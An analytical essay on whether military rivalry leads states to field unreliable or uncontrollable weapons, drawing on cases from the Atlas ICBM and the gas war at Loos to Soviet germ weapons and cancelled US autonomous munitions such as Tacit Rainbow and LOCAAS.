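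A 50 percent success rate may be enough for deterrence. On the day of the hearing, 22 of the Air Force's 27 operational Atlases were ready to fire, so about 11 would probably have worked. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, and no Soviet planner could have known which Atlases would fail. The Air Force had also chosen its 90 percent goal by weighing cost against effectiveness, and one of its generals said that the number of missiles it requested took expected failures into account. Requesting extra missiles to cover failures could also have fed the arms race, since a rival who counts launchers sees every spare as a threat.

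### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union also rushed a missile, with much deadlier results. It was developing the R-16 as a more practical successor to its cumbersome first ICBM. Khrushchev was anxious to have the new missile as more leverage against the United States, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who led the programme, pressed the designers to hurry. Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* adds that he and the chief designer hoped to please Khrushchev with a launch before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

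On 23 October, with the first R-16 on the pad, engineers found that melted insulation had caused a short circuit and set off a valve in the engine system. According to an account from KPI, a technical university in Kyiv, the commission in charge accepted the greater risk of repairing the rocket on the pad. The next day the rocket exploded while dozens of people were working around it. The Space Review puts the death toll between 60 and 150, including Nedelin. The Soviet press did not reveal what had happened until 1989.

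The explosion fits the idea that a competitor who is slightly behind has the most reason to cut corners. But it was a test accident, and the Soviet Union had not put the R-16 into service. The anniversary also gave Nedelin a deadline unrelated to American missiles. The explosion killed the programme's commander and members of its own staff, so concern for one's own side is not always enough to stop a hurried programme.

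### Missiles that fail and missiles that launch by accident

The rush to field Atlas mainly increased the risk that missiles would fail to launch when ordered, which weakened the United States. It did less to increase the risk of a launch without orders, which could have started a nuclear war. It also endangered the crews, because a spark during the loading of liquid oxygen could cause an explosion.

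The same loading procedure gave some protection against accidental launch. Crews had to pump about 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen into an Atlas during the countdown, so a stray electrical signal could hardly have launched an unfuelled one. Later missiles lacked this barrier. Titan II kept its fuel on board and could launch in about a minute, and Minuteman's solid fuel was always in place. The Air Force wanted that speed mostly so that its missiles could get away before a Soviet attack destroyed them. Competition with the Soviet Union therefore removed one obstacle to accidental launch because it created demand for faster weapons, not because it led the Air Force to skip tests.

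Officials treated the danger of accidental use as a separate problem. In a published history of American nuclear weapons safety, the National Security Archive describes systematic efforts to tighten control because of the risk that somebody might seize a weapon or use it by accident or without permission. This is roughly what we would expect from Horowitz's argument about control. The military tolerated a missile with a 50 percent chance of flying but worked hard to make sure that none flew without orders. If the reports about the W47 are right, safety measures turned some warheads into duds.

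### Was the Soviet Union the reason?

Atlas meets the first two conditions for premature fielding fairly well. It fell far short of the Air Force's 90 percent reliability objective, and the generals knew it. They could reply that this objective was for a mature missile and that they had always expected reliability to start at about 50 percent and improve. But they also had a more reliable alternative in their bombers, as Bradley told the committee.

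The cause is harder to establish, because several domestic groups gained from fear of a missile gap. The Air Force, which wanted money for its missiles, produced the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, produced much lower ones. Bird and Bird also describe leaks to politicians who wanted to discredit Eisenhower. Senators John Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington, who all sought the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination, backed Air Force generals who attacked his defence policy.

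These motives don't rule out fear of the Soviet Union, since the Air Force and the senators could use the gap only because many Americans were already afraid. But they make it less likely that estimates of Soviet missiles drove the decisions. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates denied in January 1960 that there was a missile gap, yet his department kept putting missiles on alert. The estimates had fallen sharply by September 1961, and more Atlas squadrons became operational after that. By then the Air Force had already paid for many of the bases, so concurrency may explain this later fielding better than fear does.

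The best evidence that the Air Force would have waited if it had not feared a Soviet lead is the attitude of Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC when the Air Force was planning its first ICBMs. LeMay wanted a missile that could launch instantly with "acceptable reliability". Until then, he saw missiles mainly as a way to help bombers get through, and he thought their value was in their political and psychological effect. If the decision had been LeMay's, Atlas would probably have stayed in testing longer. The administration's cuts before Sputnik are further evidence, although they were meant to save money, not to make the missile more reliable.

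Fear of the Soviet Union probably did lead the United States to field Atlas before it was ready, but the missile gap was only the last and most prominent form of that fear. The decision was also much less risky than it looks, because if every Atlas had failed, SAC would still have had its bombers, which it trusted more.

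## Why did armed forces hold back from chemical and biological weapons?

History only partly supports the common claim that armed forces gave up chemical and biological weapons because nobody could control how gas drifts or germs spread. Armies went on using gas for three years after it had blown back into British trenches, and the Soviet Union ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons. Militaries that did hold back usually had another weapon they preferred, and often faced an enemy who could retaliate in kind.

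### The wind at Loos

Britain first used poison gas on 25 September 1915 at Loos, France, five months after Germany's first large chlorine attack at Ypres. General Douglas Haig used chlorine because he thought he had too little artillery, according to the University of St Andrews' *Scotlands regiments suffered heavily in the great advance*. He had 140 tons of it in 5,100 cylinders, which *The Battle of Loos, 1915* describes as intended to overcome the primitive German gas masks.

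At Loos in 1915, Haig gave the order to release the gas at 5.15 in the morning. Troops at the front reported that the wind was too calm, but the order stood. At La Bassée Canal, the officer in charge of the cylinders judged the conditions wrong and opened them only when his superiors insisted, according to the History Learning Site. Much of the gas hung in no man's land or drifted back over the British lines, according to History of War's *Battle of Loos, 25 September-14 October 1915*. It injured 2,632 British soldiers, seven of whom died. (The History Learning Site attributes all 2,632 injuries to the cylinders at the canal, but *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives the same figure for the whole British attack, which is more plausible.) The gas also hindered the infantry. In a letter quoted by the National Army Museum, one officer wrote that he couldn't see his landmarks in the German line through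 it.

The British gas attack at Loos nearly meets the four conditions for premature fielding. The gas depended on a wind that wasn't blowing, and the commanders had been warned. Britain probably wouldn't have used gas if Germany had not done so first. Before the war, all the major powers except the United States and Japan had ratified a declaration against gas projectiles, according to NDU Press (2020), though it lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. But Haig's immediate reason for using gas was a shortage of artillery, and he might have taken the same risk with any weapon that he thought could make up for it.

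The British kept using gas after the accident. They suffered about 50,000 casualties at Loos in all, so the gas injuries were a small part of the total, and few of them were fatal. Both sides used gas heavily until 1918. Blowback led them to fire it increasingly in artillery shells, which released it much further from their own trenches.

### Accidents that nobody used as an excuse

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War having promised not to use gas first, but both had also prepared to use it. The head of German chemical warfare thought attackers had the advantage because they could choose the time and place and catch defenders unready. In security dilemma terms, each side had good reason to fear waiting. Yet neither used gas against the other, even after accidents that could have served as a pretext.

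Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, describes several of them:

- In September 1939, Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge and killed German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their commanders decided that there was too little objective evidence and let the matter drop.
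- In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro puts the dead at about 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them killed by contaminated water and air. The Allies tried to cover it up.
- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

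Legro attributes this restraint to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. British officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and gave civilian chemists a say in military affairs. German generals wanted fast armoured attacks, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and slowed their troops. The Royal Air Force had little interest in gas and preferred explosives and incendiaries. But it had been pressing to bomb Germany, and Britain bombed Berlin after German bombs fell on London by accident.

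Legro compares his explanation, culture, with three others across seven cases of submarine, air and chemical warfare. Culture correctly predicts the result in all seven, and the security dilemma in only two. That is impressive, but a historian who already knows what an army did can easily find beliefs that fit. Culture is also hard to separate from fear. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, partly because it thought India was vulnerable to a gas attack. Legro replies that the British chiefs of staff still rejected the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

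Holding back from using a weapon does not remove the danger of keeping it ready. The ship at Bari was carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. Competition had therefore led the Allies to bring the gas close to the front, where it killed people although nobody had decided to use it.

### Retaliation, taboo or a poor weapon?

The most common explanation for the restraint is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, notes that enemy use was always going to be the trigger for Allied use. A wider set of wars gives this explanation a harder test. The list below draws on a 1969 US government report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), and on Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*:

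| War | Could the enemy reply with gas? | Did anyone use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, from 1915 | Yes | Yes, both sides |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes, Italy |
| Japan in China, 1939–42 | Hardly | Yes, Japan |
| Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | Disputed | No |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1962–67 | No | Yes, Egypt |
| United States in Vietnam | No | No, only tear gas and herbicides |

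Fear of retaliation fits as an explanation for Ethiopia, China, Yemen and the war between Britain and Germany. It does not fit Vietnam or the First World War, when both sides could retaliate and both used gas anyway. Price and Tannenwald add the Pacific war as another case it does not fit, because they see no threat of retaliation there and think gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Their claim that there was no threat is too strong for 1942, given Britain's worries about India, but more reasonable for the last year of the war. American troops attacked those caves with flamethrowers instead, which were hardly more humane than gas.

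Price and Tannenwald conclude that a moral taboo is needed to explain the pattern, as Price (1995) had argued in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*. They accept that states feared retaliation, but argue that decades of treaties and public revulsion made states fear gas more than firebombing, which could be just as terrible. The stigma also helped keep armies from making gas a standard weapon, so they were less ready to use it when war came.

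American soldiers do not seem to have felt this taboo very strongly. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan. But only 24 percent supported using them first, and the other 67 percent only in retaliation. Most of the men therefore accepted the rule against first use, even against an enemy that had already used gas on the Chinese.

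Gas may also be a poor weapon. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a military history blog essay, argues that chemical weapons don't work within modern ways of fighting. This fits the German generals' objections. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) adds that early victories with ordinary weapons and shortages of raw materials made gas less important to Germany. But British planners thought in 1944 that gas might break a stalled front in Italy or France, and Price and Tannenwald point out that military establishments have often rated it favourably.

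The list of wars does not show whether armed forces held back because gas had poor military value or because they feared retaliation. An enemy without gas usually had few masks too, so gas was both safer and more effective to use against Ethiopians than against Germans. Fear of retaliation and a preference for other weapons probably explain why Britain and Germany held back, but some form of taboo seems necessary to explain American restraint in the Pacific.

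None of these explanations depends mainly on armies' lack of control over the weapons. Wind could blow gas off target in every war on the list, yet armies used gas in some of those wars and not in others, so the wind cannot explain the difference.

### Germs that infected the army that spread them

Germ weapons are harder to control than gas because a disease can travel with the people who catch it. During its war in China, Japan dropped plague-infected fleas on cities and put cholera and typhoid into wells and ponds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Japan*. Estimates of the number of Chinese people killed range from 30,000 to more than 500,000, according to EBSCO's *Unit 731*, an article named after the Japanese army unit that ran the programme.

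The attacks also hurt the Japanese army. Tsuneishi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* documents more than 10,000 Japanese casualties in Zhejiang province, including 1,700 deaths. EBSCO gives a much lower figure, reporting that the unit accidentally infected more than a thousand Japanese soldiers with cholera in a 1942 field test. Either count is at least comparable to the number injured at Loos, and Tsuneishi's includes far more deaths than occurred there.

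After the germs harmed Japan's own soldiers, the unit worked on bombs that could deliver germs from further away. Harm to an army's own soldiers had also led to a search for better delivery at Loos. Restraint should have been easy for Japan, because it had plenty of other ways to attack Chinese cities. The setback may have made Japanese commanders warier of using germs, but it did not end the research.

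### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The US decision to renounce biological weapons is the best evidence that a state can give up a weapon because it cannot control the effects. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited the programme to defensive research. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics.

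His advisers had made much the same point in secret, so it was not just a public justification. In a summary that October, the National Security Council's staff called germ weapons "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even to a large area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. The staff also noted that the diseases would take time to work and that, in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, germs would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done. It concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

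Some officials disagreed about whether lethal germ weapons could be controlled. The interdepartmental report listed uncertainty over the area of effect as an argument against keeping them, but according to a footnote, tests had shown that control was possible except in a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's population or homeland. The armed forces' most senior officers were the least willing to give the weapons up. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended research for defence only, and a handwritten note on the staff summary records that the agencies agreed, except for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If military leaders had rejected the weapons because they could not control them, the Joint Chiefs should have been more willing than the civilian officials to give them up.

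The same review also covered chemical weapons. The government faced the same rival and had nuclear weapons as an alternative to both, yet it gave up germ weapons and kept lethal gas for retaliation. The staff described gas as a fast-acting battlefield weapon and lethal germs as slow, hard to confine and mainly for killing populations. The difficulty of confining germs therefore probably did matter, but so did the difference in speed and the belief that an enemy's gas attack called for a reply in kind.

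The American stockpile included 49 tons of BZ, a chemical meant to incapacitate people without killing them. According to the interdepartmental report, BZ was unlikely to be used because its effects varied widely and took a long time to appear, and because its munitions were inefficient. This is a fairly clear example of poor reliability holding back use, although the military had already adopted and stockpiled the agent.

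The United States also gave up little by ending its germ weapons programme, which cost about $36 million a year. The military had only eight aircraft sprayers for the weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review by the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, stresses that Nixon ended the programme just as it had reached fruition after 25 years. These points are compatible because the scientists had shown that the weapons could work, but the military had not bought the means to use them on a large scale.

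Politics also mattered. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review because he expected growing criticism, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The Vietnam War had made the subject more sensitive, and there had been a series of accidents with testing, transport and storage. The day after the announcement, Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell White House staff that the previous president could not have achieved it.

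### The Soviet programme

The United States gave up its germ weapons without knowing what the Soviet Union would do. The interdepartmental group warned that a British draft treaty did not provide for on-site inspections and that no country could detect violations by itself. This counts against a simple version of the race argument, in which a state never gives up a weapon that its rival may be building. But the Americans could accept the risk because they had nuclear weapons.

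The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, the programme prepared even smallpox for use as a weapon. Smallpox passes from person to person, so an attacker could not have recalled it after release.

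In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme carried on. The weapons programme had killed the state's own citizens, but the public could not hold anyone responsible because the cause was kept secret. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military's role until 1992.

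Wampler suggests that suspicion of the United States was one motive for the Soviet programme. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. This came too late to explain why the Soviet Union continued after 1972, but it would have made an American promise harder to believe. The Soviet case supports the race argument quite well, since neither side could check what the other was doing and the Soviet Union went on developing a weapon it could hardly have controlled.

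### Mines

Armed forces have never seemed very reluctant to use mines, although nobody controls a mine after laying it. A land mine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier, and it may stay live for decades after the war. A sea mine that breaks its cable can drift into the path of any ship. Mines also endanger the side that laid them. In February 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia lost the minelayer *Yenisei* to one of the ship's own mines.

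That war left drifting mines in the seas off China, where they killed civilian sailors. In response, the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose. These rules resemble the Pentagon's later requirement that an autonomous weapon finish its attack within a set time and area. But the convention did not limit how many anchored mines navies could lay, and states without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway.

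Mines are attractive because they are cheap, need no crew and keep working unattended, but the same qualities make them dangerous. An army that maps its minefields can keep its own soldiers out of them, so most of the later harm falls on other people. A small army also has no equally cheap way to hold a long border. More than 160 countries joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. This is strong evidence that fear of a rival can make states take back an indiscriminate weapon they had already given up.

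### How much did control matter?

One would expect lack of control to restrain a military most when the harm comes back on its own side and it has another weapon for the job. The cases fit this only in part:

| Case | Harm to the user's own side | Was there a good alternative? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British gas, 1915 | 2,632 injured | No, too little artillery | Use continued, with better delivery |
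| British and German gas, 1939–45 | Accidents, and fear of retaliation | Yes, explosives | Both stockpiled it and neither used it on the other |
| Japanese germs, 1942 | Over 1,000 infected, perhaps far more | Yes, ordinary weapons | Work continued on better delivery |
| American germs, 1969 | Feared epidemics | Yes, nuclear weapons | Renounced |
| Soviet germs, after 1972 | At least 66 deaths in 1979 | Yes, nuclear weapons | Development continued in secret |
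| Mines | Limited if the army keeps maps | Few as cheap | Widespread use |

Having a good alternative seems to matter more for restraint than harm to one's own side. The British at Loos suffered immediate harm but kept using gas because they were short of artillery. In the two clearest cases of restraint, the militaries had weapons they preferred. Japan is the main exception, since it had a good alternative and heavy losses of its own but still worked on spreading germs more effectively.

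There is much stronger evidence that governments develop weapons even when they are hard to control. Every government in the table knew its weapon was hard to control and still developed or stockpiled it, and the only one to renounce its weapon did so after 25 years of work. The Soviet case doesn't show whether that government would have used its biological weapons, because it never fought the kind of war it made them for.

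## Why were Tacit Rainbow, LOCAAS and similar autonomous weapons cancelled?

Between 1990 and 2010 the United States gave up four weapons that were meant, at least in part, to search for their own targets. Missed targets, high costs and the end of the Cold War explain most of these decisions, so most are poor examples of a military refusing weapons it cannot control. LOCAAS, a small tank-hunting missile, is the only one for which an analyst named officers' objections to the autonomy itself as the main reason.

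### The missile that captains did not want to fire

The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile entered service in 1982. A ship or submarine launched it towards a place where a Soviet ship might be. The missile then flew a search pattern, looked for a ship's radar signature and attacked what it found. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The US Navy retired it in 1994 without having fired it in combat.

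The missile could fly farther than the launching ship's sensors could see, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. It was also slower than sound, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that a fast ship could move a significant distance during a long flight. A missile fired at a ship 250 nautical miles away would take about half an hour to arrive, and by then a ship doing 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle would grow to about 2,800 square nautical miles. The missile could search for the ship, which partly made up for this uncertainty, but it could not accurately tell a warship from a merchant ship, and a circle four times as large would hold about four times as many merchant ships.

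Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The danger to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in a smaller conflict a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire it. McGrath also didn't want to waste an expensive missile on an empty patch of sea when he might have to fight the next day.

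The Navy would readily have used this missile only in a war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet collapse removed that prospect. The missile's retirement therefore fits the race argument about as well as it fits the argument for restraint, because the Navy fielded it against a strong rival and dropped it after that rival was gone. However, even while the missile was in service during the Cold War, the need for permission would have kept most captains from firing it.

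### Tacit Rainbow

Tacit Rainbow was a small jet-powered missile for attacking air-defence radars. In the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese crews had defeated radar-seeking missiles by switching their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Tacit Rainbow was supposed to stay in the air until the radars came back on. After an aircraft released it, it would fly to a set area, circle for a claimed 80 minutes and dive on any radar on its target list that started transmitting. If the radar went silent, the missile would go back to circling. It could be useful without hitting anything if it frightened crews into keeping their radars off while the bombers flew past.

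Tacit Rainbow went badly almost from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991). In September 1981 the Air Force gave Northrop a contract with a target cost of $110.9 million and expected it to finish development in under two years. The Air Force skipped the two phases in which a programme normally works out what it needs, and the services issued a clear requirement only in 1985. By 1983 the Air Force knew that the design did not meet its specification, but it carried on. In 1986 it capped its own costs at $372.2 million, a limit that Northrop passed in early 1989. The Navy pulled out that April. The Inspector General put the estimated cost of the whole system, from 1982 to 2000, at about $4 billion.

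Tacit Rainbow missed in more than half of its 16 flight tests and succeeded in only two of the last ten, according to a GAO passage quoted in The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow*. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent, so at best the missile was about as reliable as the Atlas missiles that the Air Force kept on alert in 1961. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) found that the Air Force still planned to commit to production before operational tests had shown that the missile worked. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the programme in December 1990.

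This case is weak evidence of military caution, because the Air Force was ready to produce a missile that usually missed, and its civilian superior blocked production. The Inspector General criticised requirements, costs and quality control, while the museum attributes the cancellation to the budget.

Military rivalry may have indirectly harmed Tacit Rainbow. Until 1986 the Air Force kept the programme highly secret, presumably to hide it from the Soviet Union. The secrecy exempted it from review by the Pentagon's acquisition board, and the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that this let the Air Force get around its own rules. Competition can therefore weaken scrutiny even when no official decides to accept a worse weapon.

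### LOCAAS and the problem of false alarms

Targets were harder to find for LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, than for Tacit Rainbow because a parked tank does not transmit anything. LOCAAS scanned the ground with laser radar, which maps an object's shape by measuring the distance to many points. Its software then looked for shapes that matched tanks or missile launchers. Its manufacturer told Warwick, a reporter for FlightGlobal, that on the last flight of an unpowered version, it picked a Scud missile launcher out of an array of tanks and would have hit it directly.

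The Air Force wanted a powered version of LOCAAS that could search for about 30 minutes and cost no more than $30,000. A longer search makes recognition much harder. *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, a briefing slide from the Federation of American Scientists, lists advanced recognition software as a requirement for limiting false alarms over a wide area. The weapon destroys itself when it attacks, so one that attacks a false target on the way to the tanks never reaches them.

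Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software produces one false alarm for every 20 square kilometres it scans, on average. If false alarms occur at random, the chance of scanning an area *A* without one is e^(−*A*/20):

| Area scanned before reaching the tanks | Chance of getting there without a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 95% |
| 10 square kilometres | 61% |
| 50 square kilometres | 8% |

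To search 50 square kilometres as safely as one, the software would need a false-alarm rate fifty times lower.

Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, though its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". The project, whose demonstration cost $33 million, also faced a funding shortfall, according to FlightGlobal. At the time, the Air Force was reviewing a study of small munitions that also affected a rival Boeing bomb. On 21 October 2005, Lockheed Martin tested a version with an operator in the loop and redirected it in flight, according to Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005).

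The Air Force never fielded it. In a 2011 report, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, blamed "unease among senior airmen with autonomous battlefield robots". The think tank thought the technology had apparently worked by 2005 and that a cultural preference for tight control over attacks had stopped it. The passage is reproduced in *Would this have been tested at Groom?*, a post on an internet forum (McDowell, 2011).

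This is the best evidence that officers rejected a weapon because it chose its own targets, but it is an analyst's judgement, not an Air Force statement. It is also hard to reconcile with the October 2005 test, because if officers had objected only to the lack of an operator, adding one should have saved LOCAAS. Perhaps the operator was added too late, or perhaps the change removed much of the weapon's appeal, since a munition that needs a radio link and somebody watching it has less advantage over an ordinary guided bomb.

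### NLOS-LS and Golden Horde

LOCAAS technology survived for a few years in the Army's Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System (NLOS-LS), a box of 15 missiles that soldiers could fire remotely. The system was to have two types of missile. The Loiter Attack Missile used LOCAAS technology, but the Army delayed its funding. According to the Army, the Precision Attack Missile received its target before launch and could receive updates on the target's location in flight, so it was semi-autonomous.

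The Precision Attack Missile succeeded on 12 of its first 17 flights, then failed on four of six in a test with soldiers in New Mexico in early 2010, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Defense One's *Embattled missile program meets its demise* (2010) reports that a Pentagon testing official told senators the missile was 61 percent reliable, against a requirement of 85 percent. Defense One attributes that figure to the soldiers' test, but the success rate in that test was 33 percent, and 61 percent matches the record for all 23 flights, 14 of which succeeded.

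Reliability also affected the cost of each successful shot. The Army expected to pay about $300,000 per missile, or roughly $350,000 per successful shot at 85 percent reliability, $490,000 at 61 percent and $900,000 at 33 percent. Raytheon, the manufacturer, said it had fixed the faults and could get the price below $200,000 per missile. The Army had spent more than $1 billion by the time it ended its part of the programme that spring. It said NLOS-LS was not a cost-effective way to hit targets precisely. The cancellation is very weak evidence about attitudes to autonomy, because the missile that failed was the one whose targets soldiers chose.

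Golden Horde, a later Air Force experiment, came much closer to working. Engineers modified Small Diameter Bombs to exchange data and divide targets among themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory acknowledged in *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* that the bombs missed their intended targets in the first test, in late 2020. In February 2021, four bombs identified a target that had just appeared, assigned themselves to several targets under preset rules and struck them at coordinated times, according to an Air Force text reposted by MilitaryLeak (2021). A test with six bombs that May met all three of its objectives, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021).

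Ten days later General Arnold Bunch, who led the Air Force's materiel command, called Golden Horde a success but said the Air Force would not yet turn it into a regular weapons programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program* reports that he wanted simulations to show what the Air Force would gain from the system, and that parts of it might go into other weapons. The Air Force had declined to field an autonomous weapon that had just worked, while China was visibly catching up. This is not strong evidence of restraint, because Bunch said only that the bombs' benefit was still unproven, not that he distrusted them.

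### Did any weapon fail only because it chose its targets?

| Weapon | Technical failure | Cost | Loss of the threat | Unwillingness to let it choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Rainbow, cancelled 1990 | Missed in over half of 16 flights | Far over budget | Cold War ending | No clear evidence |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk, retired 1994 | Confused merchant ships with warships | Too expensive to waste | Soviet Navy gone | Yes, except in all-out war |
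| LOCAAS, dropped after 2005 | Risk of false alarms | Funding shortfall | Few enemy tanks to fight | Yes, according to a think tank |
| NLOS-LS, cancelled 2010 | 61% reliable, 85% required | $300,000 per missile | Few enemy tanks to fight | Little evidence |
| Golden Horde, not adopted in 2021 | Missed at first, then worked | Benefit unproven | No | Not a stated reason |

None of the five programs clearly failed for the last reason alone. LOCAAS comes closest, but it also had funding problems, and target recognition was technically hard.

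It is also difficult to separate technical failure from unwillingness to use autonomous weapons. McGrath was reluctant to fire the anti-ship Tomahawk largely because it might sink the wrong ship, and he would probably have minded its autonomy much less if it had recognised ships well. His reluctance supports Horowitz's claim that militaries want weapons that work, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a reliable weapon because a person was no longer choosing each target.

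### Autonomous weapons that armed forces accepted

Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Defensive guns and missiles are the usual examples, but a few offensive weapons have also entered service.

Israel's Harpy, which chooses its own targets and can search for radars for two and a half hours, does almost the same job as Tacit Rainbow. *Army of None* lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers. These sales, and the fact that Tacit Rainbow usually missed, suggest that autonomy was not the main reason the Pentagon cancelled it. The United States is not on the list, though, so American officers may have been stricter about autonomy than others.

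Harpy's users accept it largely because few civilian objects emit a signal like an air-defence radar's. CAPTOR, an American naval mine in service through the 1980s and 1990s, had a similar advantage because it released a torpedo that chased submarines, and almost every submerged submarine belongs to a navy.

The US Sensor Fuzed Weapon attacks tanks, as LOCAAS was supposed to, but it searches for only a few seconds. An aircraft drops a canister that releases ten submunitions, each of which throws out four discs the size of hockey pucks. The discs use laser and infrared sensors to find vehicles, then fire a metal slug down through the roof. Together the 40 discs cover several acres, far less than the one square kilometre in the top row of the false-alarm table, so the crew must already know that there are tanks below. Scharre compares the weapon to a salvo of 40 homing missiles.

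Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, could be fired at an area where its radar seeker would look for armoured vehicles. That suited a war against tank columns much better than Afghanistan, where targets were often close to civilians. Britain kept the missile and in 2008 added a laser mode, which gave crews more control because the missile homes in on a spot they mark. Israel made a similar change with the Harop, a successor to Harpy with a communications link that lets an operator pick the target.

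### Most of the cancellations came in quiet times

Cheney cancelled Tacit Rainbow thirteen months after the Berlin Wall fell, and the Navy retired its anti-ship Tomahawk when it no longer faced a Soviet fleet. LOCAAS and NLOS-LS lost support while American forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The race argument also predicts such cancellations, so these four cases do little to decide between the two positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious militaries cancel such weapons 80 percent of the time, whatever their rivals do, while militaries that fit the race argument cancel 70 percent in quiet times but only 20 percent under pressure from rivals. Each quiet-time cancellation would favour the caution position by 8 to 7, and four independent ones would favour it by only about 1.7 to 1. A single cancellation under strong pressure would favour it by 4 to 1.

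How the American military behaved in the 1980s, when it faced a strong rival, is more informative. The Navy fielded a missile that its officers were reluctant to fire, and the Air Force continued with Tacit Rainbow after learning that the design was inadequate. This supports the race argument only modestly, because there is no evidence that either service would have waited if the Soviet Union had been weaker.

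The Navy's later treatment of combat drones, by contrast, shows that a service can hold back a technology even when it faces a strong rival. Chinese missiles could outrange the jets on American aircraft carriers, and Congress was pressing for a long-range combat drone. In 2011 and 2012 the Navy nevertheless scaled its plans back to a surveillance drone, and it later settled on a tanker to refuel crewed jets. Scharre attributes this to intense cultural resistance within the military to giving combat jobs to uncrewed aircraft. But this resistance wasn't mainly a judgement about reliability, since it extended to drones under human control, and pilots may have been protecting their own role.

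### Similar weapons since 2022

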